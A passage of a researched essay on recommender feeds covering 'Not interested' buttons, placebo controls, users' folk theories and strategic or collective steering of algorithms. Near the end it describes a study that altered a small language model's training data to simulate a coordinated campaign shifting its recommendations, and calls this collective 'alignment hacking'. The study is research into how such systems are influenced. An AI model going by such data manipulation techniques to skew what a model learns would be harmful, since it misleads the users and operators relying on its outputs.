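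This is an expert's description rather than a published measurement. Users could easily miss it, because a temporary change and a true reset look the same at first. The Italian TikTok user who refreshed his feed and reported more variety could have had either.

Deleting the viewing history goes further, because it removes evidence the system uses to infer an interest. When Liu and colleagues deleted the 40 videos in their accounts' viewing histories, the topic's share of YouTube's home page fell by an average of 77%, although the fall was not statistically clear for antitheism. A real user would have to pick out the relevant videos from a much longer history, or delete everything and lose the recommendations they like.

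Romano's most thorough suggestion is to open a new account, though TikTok may still carry over information from the old one if the person uses the same phone. Kaplan and colleagues guarded against this by resetting each device's advertising identifier and wiping the app's data before creating their accounts, but they did not test whether it happens. Romano also suggests searching for other topics and engaging with them, which is easier but does not erase the old history.

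### How much a button should remove

YouTube replied to Mozilla that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. The company also said that the report ignored how YouTube's systems work, according to 9to5Google. Mozilla had partly conceded the first point when describing its methods, where it accepted that one objection need not suppress every later video on a topic.

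Platforms have good reasons to leave some related videos in place. A single press is ambiguous, and the dislike may not last. Early research for *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) identified a drawback of "Not interested": it could permanently remove content when a person had only temporarily lost interest. Liu and colleagues, who favour making the buttons better known, also warn that people could use them to shut out opposing political views.

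The echo-chamber argument is much stronger for politics than for diet videos or footage of injuries. It also does not fit well with Liu and colleagues' results from the month before YouTube's reply. Repeated use of "Not interested" removed most political videos from the home page, including videos from channels the accounts had never marked, so a persistent user could come close to filtering out a topic there, whatever YouTube intended.

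A feedback button could sensibly aim to reduce a topic to the level a new account would see, as the button did in Kaplan and colleagues' cooking trial. That would undo the personalisation without removing the topic entirely. But about one video in twelve would still be about cooking, which is too many for someone whose eating disorder makes such videos distressing. A button that has the same effect for everyone cannot serve both that person and someone who is merely bored with recipes.

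Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-wrote the 2026 study, argued in Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't do what the platform says it does is a deceptive design, which European law prohibits. TikTok had not replied to the outlet about the study when the article appeared.

### Satisfaction with controls that do nothing

People may like having a control even if it has no effect, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that it works. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this in *The illusion of control* (2018) with a slider that supposedly let people choose how popular the posts shown in a Twitter feed would be. In the placebo version, moving the slider only shuffled the posts. It still raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with having no slider. When posts contradicted the setting, participants also found ways to explain how they fitted it.

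A newer paper that Vaccaro co-wrote, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. In its experiment, 762 American adults each browsed a Twitter feed for one minute with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale.

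The average benefit was small partly because only 28% of the people with a placebo slider used it. Using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. The swap button had no practical effect on satisfaction, and neither did shuffling the feed for people who had no controls. The researchers therefore think the benefit came from expecting the slider to work, rather than from clicking something or seeing unexpected posts.

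The 2018 result may have been larger because that study showed ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new posts, which was useful even if the slider chose them at random. In the later study, people could see more posts by scrolling. Follow-up tests with 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds also found small effects, so the first group's lack of interest in Twitter probably doesn't explain the difference.

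Both sliders changed the feed immediately, whereas someone who presses "Not interested" may wait hours or days to see whether anything has changed. Hsu and colleagues did not test a control with that kind of delay, or whether people stay satisfied with a placebo after weeks of use.

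## Where users' beliefs and system behaviour differ, and when it matters

Almost every participant in Milton and colleagues' workshops said that the buttons for rejecting content did not work, but audits of TikTok and YouTube found that such buttons have an effect. Both can be right, because a button can have an effect without doing what the user intended. The table sorts these mismatches into five kinds.

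| Subject of the belief | A user may assume that | But possibly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signals | an angry comment counts against a post | the system counts any comment as interest |
| Breadth | blocking a creator removes the topic | only that creator's posts disappear |
| Duration | an objection lasts until the user withdraws it | its effect fades, or ends when the user watches something similar |
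| Aim | the feed selects what the user would choose on reflection | the company tunes it for time spent or activity |
| Cause | a like changed the feed | the feed would have changed anyway |

### Which signals count, and how broadly

Some workshop participants wanted to correct posts that stigmatised mental illness, but worried that commenting would fill their feeds with similar posts. On X they would have good reason to worry, because the published formula gives a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like.

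Other signals may not register at all. Mosnar and colleagues found that TikTok's exported data lacked likes and follows even for ordinary accounts used only through the website, but included those made in the mobile app. The recommender may therefore never use likes made on the website, although their absence from the exported data doesn't prove this.

Even a search can be a poor sign of a user's political leaning. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained accounts to appear left-leaning or right-leaning, partly by searching for accounts such as "foxnews". In the nine successfully trained left-leaning accounts, 45% of recommended videos leaned left and 5% leaned right. The paper calls a search a "direct and unambiguous signal of user intent", which is true of an account built to have one political leaning, but a real person may look up Fox News to find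 out what the other side thinks.

Controls can cause problems when they cover a different set of items from the one the user objects to. One participant in Milton and colleagues' study described a creator whose videos ranged from ghosts to horror, and wanted finer control than the platform offered. Others blocked creators to get rid of a type of content. Blocking a creator removes all of that creator's posts, which may include some the user wants, and does not affect similar posts from other creators.

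### A button that wears off

Participants in the same workshops said that rejected content "will come back", and some suspected that the algorithm was testing them. An invented example shows how a working button could give this impression. Suppose that a topic fills 20% of a feed, and that pressing a button cuts it by 80%, but the effect halves every two days. After *t* days, the topic's share of the feed is:

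20% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5^(t/2))

| Days since the press | Remaining cut | Topic's share of the feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 4% |
| 2 | 40% | 12% |
| 4 | 20% | 16% |
| 6 | 10% | 18% |

By the sixth day, the user sees 18 of these videos in every hundred instead of 20, a difference hardly anyone would notice. Someone who expected a permanent effect will conclude that the button is broken or that the platform lied. But if the user watches 100 videos a day, the single press has removed about 40 of the 120 videos on the topic that would otherwise have appeared over the six days. Someone who knew that the effect fades could press again every two days, which would remove about 69 if each press restored the full cut.

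The effects of real buttons may not fade like this. When a topic returns, a user can't tell whether the button's effect has worn off, watching similar videos has undone it (as in Kaplan and colleagues' audit), or the topic has become more popular.

Whether the platform lied also depends on what it promised. A user who clicks "Not interested" is only giving an opinion, but most people would expect "Don't recommend channel" to be permanent.

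### What the system aims at, and what caused a change

People sometimes watch content they don't enjoy, and a system tuned for watching time could still count those sessions as successes. One of Milton and colleagues' participants described getting "sucked into watching the content" and "reveling in self-hatred". Kaplan and colleagues quote TikTok's advice for shaping a feed, which is to "simply use and enjoy the app". This assumes that people enjoy what they watch.

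The aim also varies between platforms. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, some companies charge advertisers for the number of people who see an ad, while others more often charge for actions such as clicks. A company may therefore care more about keeping people on the platform or about getting them to interact, depending on how it makes money.

Users can also attribute too much intent to a company. Some workshop participants believed that platforms set out to affect their well-being. A company that only wanted people to watch for longer could produce the same upsetting feed without intending to upset anyone, so the feed itself is weak evidence of malice. (It is still a reason to change the feed.)

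Users have the most trouble detecting their own mistakes about what caused a change in their feed. Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of accounts that watched every video, but only one account in each pair liked videos that matched preset interests or came from popular creators. The researchers expected personalisation to bring more niche videos with fewer plays. Between the first 125 videos and the last 125, average plays fell by 64% for the accounts that liked videos and by 66% for the accounts that never did. A user who had liked videos and noticed the drop might well credit the likes.

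### How accurate a theory has to be

A mistaken theory may do no harm if it leads to the right action. The classic example is the home thermostat. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) drew on interviews about energy with 30 Michigan households, eight longer interviews about heating with 12 people, and automatic recordings from 26 New Jersey houses.

Kempton uses the term feedback theory for the roughly correct view that a thermostat is a switch which holds a temperature. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a tap, and a higher setting produces heat faster. Bill, a well-educated interviewee in his thirties, compared it to a car's gas pedal. Kempton estimated from the interviews and two small studies by other researchers that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory.

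The valve theory is wrong about the furnace, but it often gives good advice:

- It tells people to turn the heat up in cold weather. A perfect thermostat would make this unnecessary, but in many houses the outlying rooms do get colder.
- It tells someone coming into a cold house to set the dial high for a while. The furnace runs no faster, but the person's clothes and the walls are still cold, so air at the usual temperature doesn't yet feel warm.
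- It predicts that a lower setting at night saves fuel, which is true. One husband who reasoned from the feedback theory insisted that reheating the house would use up the savings.

The theory can also lead people to keep adjusting the dial for no reason, and to waste fuel if they forget to turn it back down.

Kempton argues more convincingly that a wrong theory can work than that it works better than the right one. The husband's mistake was about how houses lose heat, and people can hold the feedback theory without making it. Someone who understands the thermostat can also turn it up when they come in from the cold. The recordings don't settle the matter, because they came from different people than the interviews. In one house the dial moved at least hourly whenever someone was awake, which fits the valve theory, but Kempton notes that a family disagreement about the temperature could also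 explain it.

Some people hardly use the controls, so their theory of how the system works makes little difference. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* examined a year of radiator settings from 47 flats and classed about a quarter of households as making little or no use of the controls.

People can find a thermostat routine that works without understanding why, because a house warms up within hours and the same setting does much the same thing each time. This is harder with a feed, which responds to many actions at once and also changes for reasons unrelated to what the user does.

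A wrong belief about a feed matters when it leads someone to act differently than they would with a correct belief, and they end up worse off as a result. Someone who thinks the algorithm "knows" they love pottery would still watch pottery videos if they learned that it only estimates probabilities. But someone who argues with every offensive post, thinking this will make the system show fewer of them, could end up seeing more.

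### Teaching people how a recommender works

If accurate beliefs matter, teaching people how the system works should give them better results. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested this with 62 people aged 18 to 35, only one of whom reported any familiarity with computer science. For five days, the participants used an experimental internet radio service that let them rate songs, say what was wrong with a song ("too mellow"), ask for more or less of a style, and rule out whole decades.

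The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. Both had a 15-minute lesson on using the service, and one had another 15 minutes on how it chose songs, including how it used the words people write about artists to judge which artists were similar. This knowledge was practical because a distinctive term such as "Merseybeat" should steer such a system better than a broad one such as "oldies".

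The extra lesson improved people's answers to questions about which action would achieve a given goal, both straight after the lesson and five days later. Using the service did not significantly change the other group's scores, but their confidence that they understood it rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, almost level with the taught group's 5.3.

Better understanding did not clearly lead to better results. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with their playlists, and people's final level of understanding did not predict their satisfaction. People whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the service had been worth the effort. They also tended to be more satisfied, though this link was just short of statistical significance. Each link accounted for only 6% or 7% of the variation between people.

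Kulesza and colleagues conclude that improving people's understanding helped them adjust the recommender. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they randomised who got the lesson, not whose understanding improved. People who got good results may have paid more attention and learned more as they went. The researchers reply that improved understanding was correlated with making more adjustments only in the taught group. But with 30 people in one group and 32 in the other, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance.

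A limited music library may also have held satisfaction down, since understanding the system better couldn't give participants songs it didn't have. The service had about 5,300 artists, and one participant praised the system but wanted more music.

The lesson had a clearer benefit for general confidence with computers, which rose for 22 of the 30 people in the taught group and 16 of the 32 in the other group.

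### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can be true and still mislead by leaving something out. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes an explanation's soundness, the extent to which each part is true of the system, from its completeness, how much of the system it covers.

TikTok's explanation that an account had "commented on similar videos" was unsound, because the account had never commented. "This video is popular in your country" may be sound, but it leaves out nearly everything about why this particular user got the video. In the invented example, "pressing this button gives you fewer of these videos" is also sound, but it misleads the user because it doesn't mention that the effect fades.

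In the 2013 study, 17 people each received up to eight song recommendations with explanations on paper, and after each song they said why they thought the system had chosen it. The recommender found listeners with similar tastes, then picked songs using 100 decision trees, which are sets of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanations showed some of the real trees, while the least sound replaced them with a single test on one feature. The more complete explanations showed more of the similar listeners, and the most complete added a diagram of the whole process.

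| Explanation | Participants' understanding | Benefit compared with effort, as participants saw it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very sound and very complete | Three of the four highest scores | Fairly high |
| Very complete but much simplified | Second-highest average | Highest |
| Very sound but incomplete | Among the lowest scores | Low |
| Medium on both | Mostly near the lowest scores | Low |

The researchers had expected the medium version to offer the best balance. Instead, completeness seemed to matter more than soundness, although simplifying had a drawback. The three people who trusted their explanations least were all in the group with the much simplified version. One of them could not see why the explanations kept mentioning only loudness.

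Each group had only four or five people, so these results are only suggestive. The study shows what helped participants describe the recommender, but they could not adjust it, so what would have helped them steer it remains untested. The participants who understood the recommender best were, if anything, slightly less satisfied with the songs.

Every participant had a complete list of the features the recommender used, but all of them at some point assumed it had other information, such as the singer's tone of voice. Evidently, publishing a full explanation doesn't stop people from believing that a system uses information it doesn't have.

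### Whether algorithmic literacy is the answer

Researchers and educators often propose algorithmic literacy as a remedy for mistaken beliefs about feeds. DeVito defines it as the "capacity and opportunity" to be aware of algorithmic systems and how they affect one's goals, and to turn that understanding into a strategy for reaching them. The case for it is strongest where a control works but people misuse it or don't know about it. In a short lesson, YouTube users could learn that "Not interested" exists, or the user in the invented example could learn to press again.

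Knowing how a feed works is much less useful without a control to apply that knowledge to. Kulesza and colleagues' radio service gave people far more ways to adjust it than most feeds do, and even there the lesson did not clearly make them more satisfied. A participant in Milton and colleagues' study saw their feed drift from science and gardening to "bare-feet anti-vaccine content" and could find no way to reset it. Some platforms do offer a reset, so better information might have helped. But users cannot stop a feed from being tuned for watching time just by understanding that it is.

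A lack of control can also make people less willing to learn. The 2013 study cites earlier work by Bunt and colleagues, who found that people with no direct control over a system had very little interest in explanations of it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) notes that early research on explaining Facebook's News Feed found limited benefits, partly because the explanations were too generic or not relevant enough to the individual user.

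What users learn about a system can also go out of date. DeVito imagines a closeted queer woman who tags her Facebook posts carefully so that her family won't see them. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something and the tags stop protecting her. Her outdated theory could be worse than having none, because it gives her the confidence to post.

TikTok appears to have changed in ways that would affect such lessons. An audit by Boeker and Urman found that following creators had the strongest effect on the feed. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the audit more than three years later, watching had the strongest effect. The overlap between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had also fallen, from 35% to 10%.

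Even within the newer audit, the effect of likes changed over time. Accounts that liked videos on set topics at first got fewer videos on those topics. After about 1,000 videos the share rose sharply, and it eventually exceeded the share for accounts that only watched such videos for longer. Two people who tested the same tip at different points could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Some of these differences may come from the methods rather than from TikTok, because the researchers found that a different measure could reverse a result, and many of the likes may not have registered.

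DeVito argues that because platforms keep changing, literacy should mean continually revising one's theories, not learning a fixed checklist of skills. This is more realistic than teaching people ranking weights, but it leaves users with the work of keeping up. Kempton's interviews suggest that many won't keep up. One interviewee, Bill, worked out a version of the feedback theory while answering questions, but said seven months later that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits.

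It makes more sense to teach users the few things that are likely to stay true, such as that watching something out of anger may count as interest, and that one change in a feed is weak evidence of what caused it. Details that change are better explained next to the control, where the company can update them. If a button's effect lasts about a week, a label saying so would correct users' mistaken beliefs about how long it lasts, without their having to learn how algorithms work.

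*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a log where users could see the instructions they had given their feed, edit them, and make each one stronger or weaker. Users would no longer have to remember what they had asked for, but an instruction could stay in the log long after it had stopped affecting the feed.

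## What happens to the system when users act strategically

A recommender system learns from what users do, so people who change their behaviour to steer it also change what it learns. Engineers usually assume that a reaction to an item depends on the user and the item, not on the algorithm that picked it. If so, a skip shows that the user did not want the video, and the company can use it to rank tomorrow's feed, train next year's model or predict how people would respond to a redesign.

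The assumption is doubtful. In the music-player experiment that Cen and colleagues ran, people rated more songs when they read that ratings counted. Theorists describe this behaviour as a game in which the platform commits to a rule and the user then decides how to act. In simplified form, naive and strategic users face different problems:

naive user: choose b to maximise u(b, z)

strategic user: choose b to maximise u(b, z) + δV(R(b))

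In this notation, z is the item on the screen, b is what the user does with it, and u is the enjoyment they get now. R is the platform's rule for turning behaviour into later recommendations, V is the value the user places on the resulting feed, and δ is the weight they give to the future. Only the strategic user's choice depends on R, so changing the rule can change how that user responds to the same video.

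### Gossip and documentaries

Suppose a user would click 80% of the gossip they see and 40% of the documentaries, and the system divides the feed in proportion to those rates. Gossip gets two thirds of the feed, but the user wants an even split. They can get it by skipping half the gossip they would have clicked, which brings both rates to 40%. They could also click documentaries they don't want to watch until both rates reach 80%.

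| What the user does | Gossip clicked | Documentaries clicked | Gossip's share of the feed | Clicks per 100 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks whatever appeals | 80% | 40% | 67% | 67 |
| Skips half the appealing gossip | 40% | 40% | 50% | 40 |
| Clicks extra documentaries | 80% | 80% | 50% | 80 |
| Sets an even split with a slider, then clicks whatever appeals | 80% | 40% | 50% | 60 |

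Both tactics produce the feed the user wants, but a company that counts clicks loses from one and gains from the other. Both also leave a false record. Suppose the company is considering adding the slider in the last row. The records of the user who skips gossip would lead it to predict 40 clicks per 100 items, the same as now, so it might decide not to add the slider. But with the slider, the user would have no reason to skip gossip and would click 60. A live test could reveal this if participants noticed the slider and trusted it enough to stop skipping.

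### When strategic users help the platform

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), an earlier paper by three of the music-player researchers, gives a general theory of such cases. In its model, the system has a fixed list of user types, such as horror fans, comedy fans and people who like both. It updates its estimate of the user's type with each click and settles on the type that fits best, even if none fits well. A strategic user knows this and chooses behaviour according to how good the feed will be in the long run, minus a penalty for acting unnaturally. Waiting longer before using the data would not remove the incentive to act strategically, because these users care about which feed they end up with, not how soon they get it.

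Suppose someone likes eight of the ten horror films on a service and two of the ten comedies. If they click everything they like, the system infers that they enjoy both genres and shows them equal amounts of each, and they click half of what they see. If they ignore the two comedies they like, the system infers that they are a horror fan and shows them almost nothing but horror, and they click 80% of it. Both the user and the platform are better off, because the user has made up for the platform's crude categories.

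Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behaviour cannot lower the payoff of a platform that keeps its rule if the platform's interests and the user's are identical. The same holds if the platform gains from every click while the user gains or loses an equal amount, depending on the item. The gossip reader falls outside both cases because they care about the mix of the feed as well as each item, which is how the company could lose 40% of the reader's clicks.

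### When they mislead it

Strategic clicks can mislead a company that wants to change the rule. The horror fan has never clicked a comedy, so the system has no record of the two comedies they like. If the company begins to push down toxic films, including many of the fan's favourite horror films, the fan might do better by posing as a comedy fan. Cen and colleagues show that the company can then predict that a change will reduce clicks when it would actually increase them.

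Their general result concerns how wrong such a prediction can be. Let ζ be the gap between the best and worst payoffs the company could predict under the new rule. Then, however small the change to the rule, there is a version of it, and a user with suitable tastes, for which:

error ≥ √(ζ² − 4(β − α)) − ε

Here α and β are lower and upper limits on the variance of the platform's payoff, and ε can be as small as one likes. If the variance hardly changes from case to case, the error is about ζ, the worst possible value, even for a system that can represent almost any pattern of behaviour. But with naive users, the error shrinks towards zero as the system's model of them becomes finer.

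The theorem shows that a company cannot guarantee accurate predictions just by keeping its changes small. It does not show how often large errors occur, and the proof can use any tastes that make the prediction fail.

Improving the system's model of its users can also backfire. A strategic user, like the horror fan, may rely on a helpful misclassification. If engineers add a user type that matches this behaviour more closely but comes with a worse feed, the user has to act even less naturally to get what they want, and the platform's payoff can fall.

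Users in the model know the rule perfectly, which real users don't. Cen and colleagues say that mistaken beliefs would make the problems worse, though they leave the analysis to later work. This could happen if, for example, someone withholds likes from a system that ranks purely by watching time. Their feed stays the same, but they still leave a false record.

### Exaggerating in order to be recognised

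Users may have reason to distort their behaviour even if the platform shares their goals exactly. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a new user who first sees a range of content (the "cold start") and then gets recommendations based on what they watched. The platform assumes that this early viewing reflects what the user likes. If it serves at least two kinds of content, and everyone likes some but not all of each kind, some users will distort their viewing once they care enough about the future.

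The proof gives a threshold. Avoiding a category is worthwhile if

δ > θ / (C + θ)

where θ is the most enjoyment the user could lose by avoiding it now and C is what they gain in each later period. For example, someone who gives up 0.4 now to gain 0.1 in every later period should do so if δ is above 0.8.

The main example in Haupt and colleagues' paper has a majority and a minority of users, and three kinds of video. At one setting of its adjustable parameter, minority users like 90% of niche videos, 90% of mainstream videos, and none of the videos aimed at the majority. After the cold start, the platform recommends niche videos to anyone who watched a niche video or watched nothing, and majority videos to everyone else. A minority user who watches a mainstream video but no niche ones therefore gets a feed they dislike. In the paper's solution, minority users avoid all mainstream videos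 and watch every niche video, including the 10% they don't enjoy.

The extra niche viewing does not follow from the rule as stated. Someone who watches nothing mainstream and nothing aimed at the majority is certain to get niche recommendations, so they gain nothing by also watching niche videos they dislike. When the future counts twice as much as the present, as in the paper, avoiding mainstream videos raises the user's total payoff only slightly, from 2.05 for watching everything they like to 2.10.

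Some people report watching things they don't care for. Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023, and about 60% said they did something to curate their feeds. One respondent made sure to finish videos in the "correct" category even when they found one uninteresting. When asked about a private mode that would not affect recommendations, 28 said they would watch different things, including topics they liked but did not want to "clog" their feed. The respondents were mostly aged 30 to 59, older than TikTok's typical users.

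Survey respondents also chose which of several videos they would watch to be shown more sport or less make-up. To get more sport, most chose videos about beard-cutting and weight loss. More than half explained their choices in terms of what is traditionally for men or for women. People who steer this way may confirm to the system a stereotype they don't hold about themselves.

Exaggeration can also harm other members of the group. If most minority users watch only niche videos, the system learns to associate the group with those videos and may fail to identify a member with more ordinary habits as part of it. Haupt and colleagues prove, for a population with two types of users, that each member would do at least as well if the others in their group behaved naturally.

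Personalisation achieves little in this example. If the platform showed everyone only mainstream videos, both groups would like 90% of them. Minority users would lose nothing, since they like niche videos no more often than that. Nobody would have a reason to pretend.

### What a platform could do about it

Haupt and colleagues propose three changes, each with a drawback:

- The platform could give minority users more weight than their numbers in the data suggest. This makes it more likely to recognise them, but also more likely to send niche videos to other people.
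- It could promise to ignore what people do with mainstream videos, as a kind of automatic private mode. Minority users could then watch these videos safely, but the system would have less evidence to go on.
- It could choose better videos for the cold start. The most popular ones are often the least informative, because everyone likes them.

Cen and colleagues want platforms to remove the reason for strategic behaviour rather than make it harder. They call a platform trustworthy if users gain nothing by strategising and get at least a minimum benefit from behaving naturally. The minimum matters because a platform that recommended only videos everyone hates would also give users no reason to strategise.

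They recommend two ways to do this. One is to offer several algorithms, so that a user whose mood changes can switch feeds instead of keeping a second account. The other is to provide feedback controls that take little effort and that the platform acts on, like the slider in the gossip example.

Such promises only help if users believe them, and many users already doubt what platforms tell them about ranking. The company may also not want to make them. Cen and colleagues accept that a platform could gain so much from strategic behaviour that it has little reason to build trust. In the gossip example, for instance, a user who clicks extra documentaries produces 80 clicks per 100 items, and giving that person a slider would cut the number to 60.

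### Steering other people's feeds

Some users try to change what other people see. TikTok users, for instance, have organised to boost posts by Black creators and books by marginalised authors. In the survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, by Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 32 of 100 people had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided interacting with it, to influence another person's feed.

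This can work because many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's tastes from those of similar people. The paper represents the data as a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and a rating in each cell, where a rating is any interaction, such as a like or a view. The system cannot learn the whole table, so it keeps only the strongest patterns of taste. A pattern's singular value measures how much of the table it accounts for, and the system drops any pattern whose value is at or below a limit L. If a minority's tastes fall below the limit, its members get popular items that they don't like at all.

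Fedorova and colleagues ask when a group of majority users can fix this by giving a niche item a rating of η, although they have no interest in it. Their main result assumes that the majority and minority have no tastes in common, that some minority users like only this one item, and that everyone in the collective gives it the same rating. The campaign is then guaranteed to work if η is lower than every majority user's rating of their own favourite, and if:

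L² < min(s², η²N + r²) − η√n × A

N is the number of people in the collective, r² is the sum of the squared genuine ratings of the niche item, and s is the singular value of the majority's weakest pattern. There are n popular items, and A is the highest total rating the collective's members give to any one of them.

To illustrate the condition, suppose there are 100 popular items, each with 100 fans who rate it 1 and like nothing else. Another 25 people like only a niche item, which they also rate 1. Each majority pattern has a singular value of 10 (the square root of 100), and the niche pattern has a value of 5 (the square root of 25). With a limit of 6, the system drops the niche pattern.

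Now one fan of each popular item gives the niche item a rating of 0.5. The right-hand side of the condition is 50 − 5 = 45, which is more than L² = 36, so the campaign works. The 25 people get the item they like, everyone else keeps their favourite, and only 1% of the majority has to take part.

If the same 100 volunteers were all fans of one hit, the campaign would fail, because the system would learn that liking the niche item goes with liking the hit and would recommend the hit to the 25 people. Such a campaign therefore needs enough supporters with varied tastes, and a fan community organised around a single creator may have trouble recruiting them.

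Real users could not check the condition, because they don't know the limit or the singular values. The paper gives a procedure for choosing η that provably tolerates small errors in these numbers, but users would still need decent estimates.

A simulation suggests that a campaign can succeed without such precision. The researchers trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, using records from 85,238 users of Goodreads, a book-rating site. For each reader, the model picked two books from a set of four. When the alternatives were by popular authors, it recommended books by ten lesser-known authors to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who had added those books to their shelves. The researchers then altered the training data to look as if an organized group had shelved these books and read earlier work by the same authors. Even the mildest version of this campaign raised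 those figures to between 90% and 100%, and the model's overall accuracy barely changed.

The improvement is large, but each author had only 10 to 26 test readers. The simulated collective also included 80% of the users whose correct recommendations contained one of the 30 most popular books, a share no real campaign is likely to reach. Fedorova and colleagues expect a smaller share would still work but did not test this.

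They also find that a campaign meant as a protest can benefit the platform. The platform's recommendations become more accurate, and if it earns money from engagement, it gains from the extra activity. In the invented case, the volunteers add 100 ratings of 0.5. This calculation leaves out the time the volunteers spend on an item they don't want, which could reduce their other activity. The same mathematics would apply to a company using fake accounts to promote its own product. The researchers suggest studying bots and coordinated negative reviews next.

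### Behaviour that people don't endorse

Strategic users know what they want and act to get it. People also click on things they wish they had not, which creates a separate problem for a system that learns from clicks. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this problem to a party where a guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

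In their model, a person has a reflective side, which decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive side, which sometimes carries on to the next item before the reflective side can object. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. An item is worth v on average, and doing something else with the time is worth W. With probability p, an item triggers the impulse to continue. The expected benefit U and the expected number of items watched T are:

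U = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers those they watched after they'd had enough. If U would be negative, they don't open the app. The table gives some invented values, with v = 1.3 and W = 1.

| Content | Items wanted | Chance of an impulse to continue | Items watched | Benefit to the user |
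| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| More compulsive | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 2.0 |
| More compulsive still | 10 | 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| Too compulsive | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |
| More interesting | 13 | 0 | 13 | 3.9 |

A platform that looks only at how much people watch cannot tell compulsive content from interesting content when both lead people to watch the same number of items. If it keeps making the content more compulsive, viewing will rise steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only compulsiveness changes, the level that produces the most viewing leaves the user with no benefit. This happens even though the platform in their model has no profit motive and is trying to make users happy, because it treats viewing as a measure of happiness.

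They find that a moderate amount of compulsive content can leave the user better off if it is also more valuable to the user's reflective side.

The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones, a judgement some people would dispute. It also assumes that the reflective side correctly predicts whether a visit will be worthwhile, so it explains sessions that run too long better than it explains why people keep opening an app they consistently regret using.

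*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

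The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied among the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological tweets |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 higher |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | 0.23 higher |
| Sadness expressed by the author | 0.22 higher |
| Partisanship of political tweets | 0.24 higher |
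| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | 0.24 higher |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | 0.17 worse |
| Reader's view of their own political side | 0.08 better |

Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected, but earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one.

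Comparing the algorithm with a chronological feed helps separate its effect from the user's own choices, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets either way. Milli and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, and got similar results when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets. They had predicted that the algorithm's tweets would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but readers reported more of all four emotions.

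The results cover only the top ten tweets on one platform in 2023, as judged by people recruited from a website for paid online tasks. They also don't show why people engage with tweets they don't want. A user might reply to an infuriating post on impulse, or after thinking it over and deciding that it needs an answer.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but may also have shown people more of the views they already held.

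In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in posts that X's algorithm promoted to 715 American users with the values those users said they held. They attributed the mismatch to tensions within engagement.

### Other systems that learn from people

Cen and colleagues intend their model to cover any system that learns from its users' behaviour. One of their examples is a hiring tool that learns an employer's preferences from the candidates the employer interviews. Another is Uber, whose drivers changed which rides they accepted and cancelled after the company changed its rules.

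Haupt and colleagues connect their results to research on how AI systems learn goals from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers what a person wants from what they do, assuming that their actions simply follow their preferences. In a later version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person can choose actions to teach the system what they want. Haupt and colleagues say that their recommender could be described as this kind of learner. Research on the cooperative version usually considers one person teaching one system. Haupt and colleagues find that when many people teach at once, as in the minority example, the system can end up with a biased picture of what a group wants.

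Fedorova and colleagues comment briefly on language models. Their simulated readers changed a model's recommendations just by changing the behaviour it learned from. The researchers call this a kind of collective "alignment hacking" that may deserve wider study in AI safety.

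## How deployed plain-language controls work

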